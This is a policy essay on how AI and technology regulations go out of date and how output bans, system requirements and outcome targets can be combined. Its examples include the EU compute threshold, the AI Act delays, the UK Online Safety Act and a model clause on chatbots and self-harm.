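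This suggests that protecting whistleblowers from dismissal is less effective than both protecting and rewarding them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but it offers them no financial reward. Volkswagen's emissions cheating lasted for years without an insider exposing it, so even a good whistleblower law can't replace testing cars on the road.

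## Keeping the rule current

A rule can stop working even if nobody games it, because the technology or its users have changed. An output ban goes out of date when systems start causing harm in ways its list doesn't cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, had no ban on apps that undress people in photographs when it became law in 2024, and legislators had to add one in 2026. A system requirement goes out of date when developers abandon the method it prescribes, or when a technical threshold no longer separates the riskiest systems from the rest. An outcome target goes out of date when its baseline does, meaning the level of harm that the law treats as normal or acceptable.

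### Do outcome targets age?

Supporters of outcome-based rules sometimes claim that these rules never age because they don't mention the technology, which is partly true. Reed and colleagues class the EU's data protection law as outcome-based, since it makes firms responsible for results such as the fair use of personal data. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority used this law, which had applied since 2018, to temporarily ban the chatbot, and no parliament had to amend anything first.

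A numerical target is more fragile. Suppose a law allows a chatbot to send at most 20 harmful replies a year per million users. The operator cuts every user's risk of receiving one by a quarter, but the chatbot also becomes popular with vulnerable people, who are more likely to receive such replies. The overall rate could still rise above the limit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per million ordinary users | 10 | 7.5 |
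| Harmful replies per million vulnerable users | 100 | 75 |
| Vulnerable users as a share of all users | 10% | 30% |
| Harmful replies per million users overall | 19 | 27.75 |

The chatbot is safer in the second year, but it breaks the law. An operator could also let its chatbot get worse and stay within the limit by turning vulnerable people away. Both problems can be corrected with the method public health statisticians use to compare death rates in young and old populations, which is to calculate what the rate would be if the mix of people were the same. With the first year's mix, the second year's rate would be 14.25, which correctly shows an improvement. But the regulator has to know which users are vulnerable, and that means collecting sensitive information about them.

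Baselines also change over time. A driverless car that matched the death rate of American drivers in 1994 would have been 59% deadlier than human drivers in 2013. Machines can also become safer than the baseline. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. If the law required only that driverless cars match the average human, a rival with five times Waymo's injury crash rate would comply. The target would still measure the right harm, but it would be easy to meet.

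Officials may not notice that a rule is outdated, or may notice and do nothing. The US limit on *Salmonella* in ground beef has not changed since 1996. Broad outcome duties can also become outdated through the guidance that regulators publish on how to meet them. Reed and colleagues find that regulators' enforcement policies are often more lenient toward firms that followed the guidance. This reduces an apparently absolute duty to something like "due diligence", so the duty stays current only as long as the guidance does.

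### What 10^25 operations measure

The best-known technical threshold in AI law is the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold ten times as high, at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use 10^26.

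For a language model, a common estimate of the training total is

> operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to do 10^25 operations, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month.

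Computing power appeals to lawmakers because a developer can measure it objectively and knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours building the means to pause AI development, makes this case and rejects capability tests as the main trigger because they can't cover every risk. A high compute threshold also spares most of the industry. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can manage training runs that large, and only once or twice a year. The threshold is meant to rise over time so that it continues to cover only those few runs.

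### How the threshold ages

The European threshold has not changed so far, while the number of models above it has grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists 33 at or above 10^25 and 22 more that might be. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so today's total is probably much higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

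Fewer models exceed 10^26. The first in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Another forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), projected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would help only briefly. About 30 models had exceeded 10^25 by April 2025, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 will exceed 10^26 less than two years later. Its central projection assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to rise tenfold every 18 months to keep pace.

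Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this requirement halves about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At eight months, matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A new model as capable as one that was worrying in 2023 may therefore be well under the threshold.

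The threshold is becoming too low if the law is meant to supervise the most advanced models, and too high if it is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. The AI Act doesn't make clear which purpose its threshold serves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, a moving standard, but ties the presumption to a fixed number.

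Computing done after training weakens the threshold further. A developer can have a model reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none attaches duties to this computing. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that does enough computing as it answers. Epoch AI usually estimates undisclosed training totals from test scores, but couldn't do so for OpenAI's o1 and o3 because these models use extra computing to answer.

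A developer can stay below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, or using more computing power when the model answers, according to Ansari, who draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. Some developers will do these things just to save money. A dishonest developer could also misreport its total, since no regulator has an independent technical way to verify it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders can't easily catch a false figure either, because their own estimates are often imprecise. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision.

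Despite these weaknesses, Ansari still recommends the threshold as a first screen, and the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 operations. But the Commission has to find such models first, which the threshold was supposed to make easy.

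### Who may change it

The Commission can change the European threshold through a *delegated act*, a measure that amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block it within three months, or six if either asks for more time. They can also revoke this power.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), it planned in July 2025 to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that a threshold review was among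 the Commission's priorities for the year. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), and the threshold was still 10^25 in September.

One reason for caution is that any new threshold the Commission picks will free some companies from the presumption and leave others bound by it, and the law gives no formula for choosing the figure. Epoch AI estimates that two older models from the French company Mistral took 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would have released both. That may be sensible, since neither is near the frontier today.

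### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

In May 2023, the European Commission asked for technical standards for high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay in November 2025. That proposal led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, 2026.

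| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment came into force on July 27, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

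The case for delay is that the Act's vague duties depend on the missing standards. Without them, the maker of a program that ranks job applicants would have had to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, then perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared. In some countries, there would have been no authority it could ask. European banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

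Critics who want opposite reforms both object to the delay, and both can fairly say that it settles nothing. Some object that people rejected by such programs must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, and that the delay rewards firms that didn't prepare. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels merely postponed the requirements without fixing them.

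The delay also enlarges an existing loophole. The duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A firm that launches its ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting them, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Firms now have sixteen more months to launch under the old rules, and those that do have a reason not to improve the design afterwards.

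Some delay was probably unavoidable because the authorities weren't ready. But firms can keep event logs and name the person who oversees a system without a technical standard, so the EU could have let duties like these start on time.

### The chatbots that Britain's law missed

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but still did not cover many chatbots. It imposes broad duties to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, but mainly on "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter each other's content, and on search engines. Ministers had introduced the bill in March 2022 with social media in mind.

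Ofcom, the regulator, explained the consequences in an open letter in November 2024. The Act covers chatbots that search several websites, chatbots that users create and share with others, and services that can generate pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time and does none of these things. A child could therefore have the same conversation about self-harm with two chatbots, and only the one that searches several websites would be regulated.

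In November 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that officials were studying the gap and that she would legislate if necessary. The Grok scandal then made the gap hard to ignore. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where people were sharing the images, but said that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to amend a crime bill so that the Act's duties on illegal content would cover all chatbots. The government proposed an amendment allowing ministers to change the Act by regulation, which is quicker than passing another bill but lets Parliament only accept or reject what ministers write.

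Even when a service is covered, the detailed measures take time. Ofcom sets them out in codes of practice, on which it must consult the public. A code then goes before Parliament for 40 days and takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. The first codes on illegal content took 16 months from consultation to taking effect, and those on protecting children took more than 14. Revisions go through much the same stages, apart from minor amendments. Ofcom began consulting on a large set of additions in June 2025 and planned to announce its decisions a year later.

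The British law's definition of who must comply became outdated, which can happen under any of the three kinds of rule. New York avoided this problem with a very broad definition, but then had to write exemptions.

### Cars without a driver's foot

American vehicle standards show how a small assumption in a rule can delay a new technology. In late 2015 Google asked the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it could treat the software as the driver. But the brake standard required a "foot control", which assumed a human driver. The agency said it couldn't resolve such wording through interpretation and would have to amend it.

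NHTSA finished the first major amendment in March 2022, six years after that letter. It dealt only with protecting people in a crash. For example, the standards were written for a front-left occupant with a steering wheel, so the agency had to specify what protection that person gets when there is no wheel. The amendment also exempted delivery vehicles that carry no people. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend the standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defogging, and lights.

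Manufacturers could apply for an exemption in the meantime. Nuro, which makes small delivery robots, applied in October 2018 to build a vehicle without mirrors or an ordinary windscreen, and in February 2020 got permission to build up to 5,000 over two years. Waymo avoided needing an exemption by using cars that still had steering wheels and pedals. The old standards therefore constrained the design of driverless cars more than their use.

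The brake standard also requires a car to be able to stop within 70 metres from 100 kilometres an hour, and that test makes as much sense for a driverless car as for any other. The foot control was only a way to stop the car. A drafter can look for details like the foot control by asking whether each clause would still make sense if a different kind of machine did the job.

### How long the changes took

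The table measures each delay from the first formal step, or from the event that exposed the problem.

| Change | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| EU ban on AI systems for intimate images | Grok scandal, January 2026 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 11 months |
| UK codes on protecting children | Consultation, May 2024 | In force, July 2025 | 14 months |
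| UK chatbot gap | Ofcom's letter, November 2024 | Promise to legislate, February 2026 | 15 months, without a fix |
| UK codes on illegal content | Consultation, November 2023 | In force, March 2025 | 16 months |
| Nuro's exemption | Application, October 2018 | Approval, February 2020 | 16 months |
| EU computing threshold | Power to amend, August 2024 | Unchanged, September 2026 | 25 months, without a change |
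| EU standards for high-risk AI | Request, May 2023 | Still delayed, July 2026 | 38 months, unfinished |
| US crash protection standards | Letter to Google, February 2016 | Final rule, March 2022 | 6 years |

Legislatures made the fastest changes, though even eight months is a long time in AI. This is surprising because people usually recommend delegated powers and outside standards on the grounds that legislatures are slow. Nine cases prove little, and the two quick changes were prompted by a deadline or a scandal. Still, the cases suggest that pressure to act matters at least as much as the length of the procedure.

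### Ways to update a rule

A legislature can let an official add to the rule. Under clause (h) of New York's law, the attorney general may ban further design features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. This allows a quick response to new manipulative features, but the power is narrow. Encouraging a teenager to attack a classmate does neither, so the attorney general probably couldn't ban it under this clause. The clause also doesn't let the attorney general remove bans. If the ban on using old health information stops chatbots from warning children about allergies, the attorney general can try to soften it through the general power to make rules, but only the legislature clearly has the power to repeal it.

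Such powers make the law less certain, because a feature that is legal today may be banned within a year. They also concentrate authority, since New York's attorney general would both write the new bans and prosecute the companies that break them. The European version has stronger controls. The Commission's power over the computing threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's experience suggests that a law could also require the regulator to publish a new figure, or its reasons for keeping the old one, by a fixed date each year.

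Outside standards bring in technical knowledge that officials lack and give firms precise instructions, but they also make the law depend on a committee that voters can't dismiss and parliaments can't hurry. The Commission at first proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a final date in case they never came. Parliament preferred fixed dates for legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final law has them. Fixed dates let firms plan, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. Drafters also have to decide whether the law refers to one edition of a standard or always to the latest one. American federal rules generally refer to a single edition, which keeps the government in control but leaves old editions in force until an agency updates the rule.

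A law can also refer to the "state of the art" and leave the details open. The preamble to the EU's new ban on intimate images takes a similar approach, treating safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The standard then rises without anyone amending it, but a small firm may not know that better safeguards exist until an inspector says its own are out of date.

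Scheduled reviews create the least uncertainty, because nothing changes until someone acts on the review, but this also means an outdated rule stays in place if nobody acts. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The AI Act already required a yearly review of its banned practices, yet the Commission's 2025 proposal contained no ban on undressing apps, and legislators added one only after the Grok scandal.

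An expiry date forces legislators to make a decision, though not necessarily a good one. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law that let messaging services scan for child abuse images while it negotiated a permanent one. The permanent law wasn't ready in time, so legislators moved the temporary law's expiry date from August 2024 to April 2026. If a whole safety law can expire, companies may also delay spending on compliance in the hope that it will. It is safer to let only a number in the law expire and to specify what replaces it. For instance, the computing threshold could rise to a stated figure after two years unless the regulator publishes reasons for choosing a different one.

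Test questions need updating most often, because developers may train on them and because models improve quickly, as GPT-5 did on OpenAI's self-harm conversations. New questions may be unfairly harder than the old ones, which a regulator can check by giving both sets to the same model. If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 84% on the new ones, a pass mark of 90% should become about 84%. But if the developer trained that model on the old questions, its 90% was inflated, and lowering the pass mark would let weaker models through. The regulator should therefore also compare the two sets on a model finished before the old questions were written, and keep a copy of that model for future comparisons.

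## Combining the three in one law

A firm can obey one part of a law and still cause the harm that another part is meant to prevent. The legal consequences then depend on how the law connects its parts, and Britain, the EU and the American states connect them differently.

### Britain's duties and codes

The UK's Online Safety Act, which doesn't yet cover every chatbot, starts from categories of content. It requires services to deal with content that amounts to a listed criminal offence, such as encouraging suicide. It also names legal content that is harmful to children, the most serious being pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

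The British Act uses its content categories to define the risks a service has to manage, whereas an output ban would make each post in those categories a violation. The service must assess how likely its users are to encounter this content and take proportionate measures against it, so most of the law consists of system requirements. A platform that hosts a post encouraging self-harm hasn't broken the law if its systems for keeping such posts away from children were good enough.

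Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice that describe how firms can comply, each with dozens of measures. For example, some services have to keep harmful posts out of the feeds their software selects for children. A firm that takes the recommended measures counts as complying with the duty they relate to, so the codes are a safe harbour. A firm may use other methods, but it must record them and be able to show that they satisfy the Act. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

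The Act sets no limit on how much harm may occur, which matters when a firm follows the code and the harm continues. For example, a video service might find in its risk assessment that teenagers are encouraging one another to self-harm in a new kind of group call, for which the code has no measure. If the service has taken every measure that the code recommends for it, Ofcom can't fine it for failing in its safety duty. The service could also drop an extra precaution that the code doesn't mention.

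Ofcom can still check whether the service carried out the measures. It can also challenge the risk assessment, because the safe harbour doesn't cover the duty to assess risks. But in this example the assessment was honest, so Ofcom would have to revise the code, which usually takes more than a year.

The safe harbour gives a small forum a list of things to do, and a platform that knows when it has done enough has less reason to delete lawful posts as a precaution. Parliament could keep most of these benefits by limiting the protection to risks that the code addresses. A firm that found another serious risk would then have to act on it. That would give firms a reason not to look hard for such risks, so someone outside would need to review their assessments.

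### Europe's new test of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after an injury. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

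A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how people could foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A chatbot for children would therefore have to be safe for them. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates.

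Proving a defect in a neural network would be too hard for most families, so the directive requires courts to presume one in certain cases, such as when the product doesn't comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the person suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required event logs. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by showing that the product was safe. The injured person must still prove causation, unless the injury is typical of the defect, in which case the court presumes causation too.

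The presumption connects a system requirement to an outcome. A regulator may never notice that a product lacks the required logs, but an injured customer's lawyer has a strong reason to look. However, the presumption applies to products that don't comply, not to firms, so it fits a missing property, such as event logging, better than a skipped step, such as a risk assessment. The requirement must also be in force already, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

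Companion chatbots mostly fall outside those requirements, so a bereaved family would probably need another way to prove a defect. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect is likely.

A chatbot company could reply that its product supplied only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old directive from a reader of an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and she suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the program that composes the advice is itself a product,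 but no court has yet settled the point.

### When compliance is a defence

Under the directive, obeying the safety rules doesn't generally protect a manufacturer from liability. The manufacturer has a defence if the law made the defect unavoidable, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Similarly, in most American states, compliance with product safety law is evidence that a product is safe but isn't conclusive.

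In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims over medical devices that passed the federal regulator's full premarket review, which took an average of 1,200 hours. The court had earlier allowed claims over devices that reached the market through a quicker procedure, in which the regulator spent about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device resembled an older one.

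Even a thorough review can miss a danger. A 1995 Michigan law shielded drug companies from most lawsuits if the federal regulator had approved the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx, an approved painkiller, in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Michigan patients generally could not sue, although patients in other states could. Michigan repealed this protection in 2023.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a narrower defence. It protects a firm that discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review if the firm substantially follows a federal risk-management framework. This rewards firms for checking for violations, but following a framework that leaves most choices to the firm is weak evidence that its product is safe.

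A sensible rule is to match a company's legal protection to the rigor of the review behind it. If government experts spend 1,200 hours reviewing a product, there is a case for shielding its maker from liability. An audit that confirms only that a company followed its own policies is some evidence of care, and California's SB 813 treats voluntary audits roughly this way.

### Governments that license private regulators

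A more ambitious way to combine the three kinds of rule is to let private firms write the system requirements and have governments judge those firms by the outcomes. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company in a given field would have to hire one of these regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also working with OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies the system would regulate.

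For driverless cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could then require its customers, the car companies, to share driving data, use machine learning to find risky behaviour and order changes. The government would track accidents among each regulator's customers and could suspend the licence of a regulator whose results were poor. Car companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete to reach the required result at the lowest cost and with the least trouble.

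Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies have no mandate to decide how much discrimination or danger is acceptable. Under their plan, elected governments would make that decision, and private experts would be paid to invent the methods. The government would also have fewer firms to watch, perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

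A private regulator can also pool evidence from many operators. A single operator with 100,000 users under 18 can prove very little from a year without injuries. A regulator with 50 customers of that size and no injuries among them could show that the average rate is below 0.6 injuries per million users a year. The average could be that low even if one chatbot were dangerous, so the regulator would still have to examine each customer.

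Capture is the most obvious danger, since a private regulator needs customers and may help them cheat. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite two failures. Credit rating agencies misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. American aviation officials had too little money to supervise Boeing properly and relied on the company to do much of the checking on its 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

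Under proposals to license competing regulators, the government would measure each regulator's results and could revoke its licence. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. But revoking a licence is difficult when there are few regulators. If one of five loses its licence, a fifth of the market may need a new regulator at once, so officials may prefer to ignore its failures.

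Measurement is the harder problem, because the proposal works only if the government can count the result. Where it can't, a lenient regulator looks as good as a strict one and is cheaper to hire. The proposal therefore works much better for car crashes than for self-harm that a chatbot encouraged, and worst for AI-assisted biological attacks. A government could license regulators on broad principles instead of numbers, but someone would still have to judge whether the regulators met them.

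A private assessment industry may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies can't support a competitive market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that having government do the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

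The voluntary audits under California's SB 813 are the closest thing to a trial in state law, but the law doesn't make the verifiers' status depend on a measured reduction in harm. In a statement on Capitol Releases praising a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman called for a competitive market in which verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes. Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers.

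### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | Main rule | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
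| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, which apply even before a company uses a model internally | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three rely mainly on system requirements, which makes sense for disasters too rare to regulate by observed outcomes. They differ mostly in how far the government goes beyond checking that developers keep their own promises.

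The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it as a separate bill seven weeks later (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The July version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53 (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

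The July bill covered developers with large research budgets. Its supporters said this would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A spending threshold avoids some of the problems of counting training operations because it could include money spent improving a finished model. But accountants can disagree about what counts as research, and the threshold would need regular revision.

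The earlier discussion draft already relied on federally licensed verifiers and set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. The July bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

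Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Requiring approval puts the burden on the developer, whose model stays off the market until the government agrees, whereas a power to block leaves officials with the burden of noticing the danger in time. Commenting on an earlier blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that an approval requirement has force only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

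The SAFE AI Act, outlined in November by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to audit, because measured growth in a capability depends on the test used.

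It is also the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as adding a rule about outcomes. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers. The rule could cover a danger that no evaluator foresaw, but it probably wouldn't help a child whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, since the child is the user, not a third party.

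The draft's main weakness is its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, and developers release new models every few months. The White House has moved faster without a new law, giving frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

### A combined rule for chatbots and self-harm

None of the federal bills focuses on the harm that the state chatbot laws have in common. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for child safety. The group wants companies to have a duty of care and to show they have met it through safety evaluations with public results. The draft below makes such a duty more specific, using illustrative numbers.

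> *Clause 1, output ban.* An operator must not send a user under 18 a message that urges suicide or self-harm or gives instructions for it. An operator that learns of such a message must report it within 3 days and correct the fault within 14 days. It is liable to a fine if it misses either deadline or if it caused the fault recklessly.

> *Clause 2, system requirement.* Before offering a new or substantially changed chatbot to users under 18, an operator must run the regulator's current test, which includes harmless questions, and publish every result. The chatbot must refer users at risk to a crisis service. The operator must assess and control the risks the test does not cover, and staff must read a random sample of real conversations every week.

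> *Clause 3, outcome target.* Every six months, an assessor chosen by the regulator must read a random sample of 3,000 conversations in which a user under 18 showed signs of planning suicide. If four or more contain a message that clause 1 forbids, the operator must find the cause and report it within 30 days. The operator is not fined for reaching four and cannot use a lower count as a defence.

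The ban covers a single terrible message, even from a chatbot that passed its tests and has a low harm rate. The duty to test catches a careless operator before any child is hurt, and its risk assessment is the only part of the law that can deal with a chatbot that deepens a child's despair over weeks without ever sending a forbidden message. The harm rate reveals faults that appear only in real use, including those of a chatbot whose developer trained it to do well on the test.

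Clause 3 triggers an investigation rather than a fine because a fine would need much stronger evidence. The clause is based on a limit of 1 forbidden message per 1,000 such conversations, and proving a breach would take at least seven forbidden messages in a sample of 3,000 conversations. The table shows how often an operator would reach each number of forbidden messages.

| True rate | Four or more in the sample | Seven or more in the sample |
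|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 7% | Under 1% |
| At the limit | 35% | 3% |
| Twice the limit | 85% | 39% |

A threshold of seven would miss a chatbot at twice the limit in most samples, while a threshold of four would usually catch it but lead to some unnecessary investigations. That is acceptable when the result is a report, but it would be unfair if the result were a large fine.

The clauses could also work against each other. If the operator were fined $25,000 for every forbidden message, any violation it found in the weekly reading under clause 2 would lead to a fine, so it would have reason to read as little as possible. Clause 1 therefore mainly punishes failure to report and correct. An operator could still worry that its reports would help a family sue, and the legislature shouldn't remove that risk entirely. The legislature could treat compliance with clause 2 as evidence of care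 and, as in Europe, presume a defect if the operator never ran the test.

Many operators also depend on a developer's model. Reed and colleagues suggest that the regulated firm should keep the main responsibility, but that others in the supply chain should also be responsible according to their contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. The law could then require the developer to run the regulator's test on its own model, pass on the results and fix faults that operators can't fix themselves.

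Most of a small firm's compliance cost is fixed. A start-up with 10,000 users under 18 might substantially change its chatbot four times a year. If it tests each change on 1,000 conversations, and a person needs three minutes to judge each one, testing takes 200 hours a year. Reading 100 real conversations a week at the same pace takes another 260 hours. At $50 an hour, the total is $23,000, or $2.30 per young user, not counting the risk assessment and legal advice. A firm with 10 million young users could do the same work for about a quarter of a cent per young user.

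The start-up also couldn't supply the sample for clause 3. If 0.15% of its young users showed signs of planning suicide each week, the share that OpenAI estimated for all its users, it would have about 15 such conversations a week and would need nearly four years to collect 3,000. An assessor could pool the conversations of 20 similar firms to reach that number in ten weeks, but could learn little about any one firm from the pooled rate. The law would therefore have to rely mostly on clauses 1 and 2 for small firms.

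A legislature could lower the cost by letting a small operator rely on the developer's test results and test only its own changes. The regulator could also pay for the pooled assessment. Exempting small firms altogether would be cheaper still, but Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge, and an exemption would make such chatbots easier to find.
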